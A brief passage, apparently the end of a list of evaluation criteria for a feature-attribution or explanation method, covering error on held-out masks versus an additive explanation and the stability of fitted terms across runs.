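- the error on masks that the fit did not use, for each number of variables kept, next to the error of an additive explanation;
- the stability of the terms, including changes of sign, across runs with different sampled masks and starting points.
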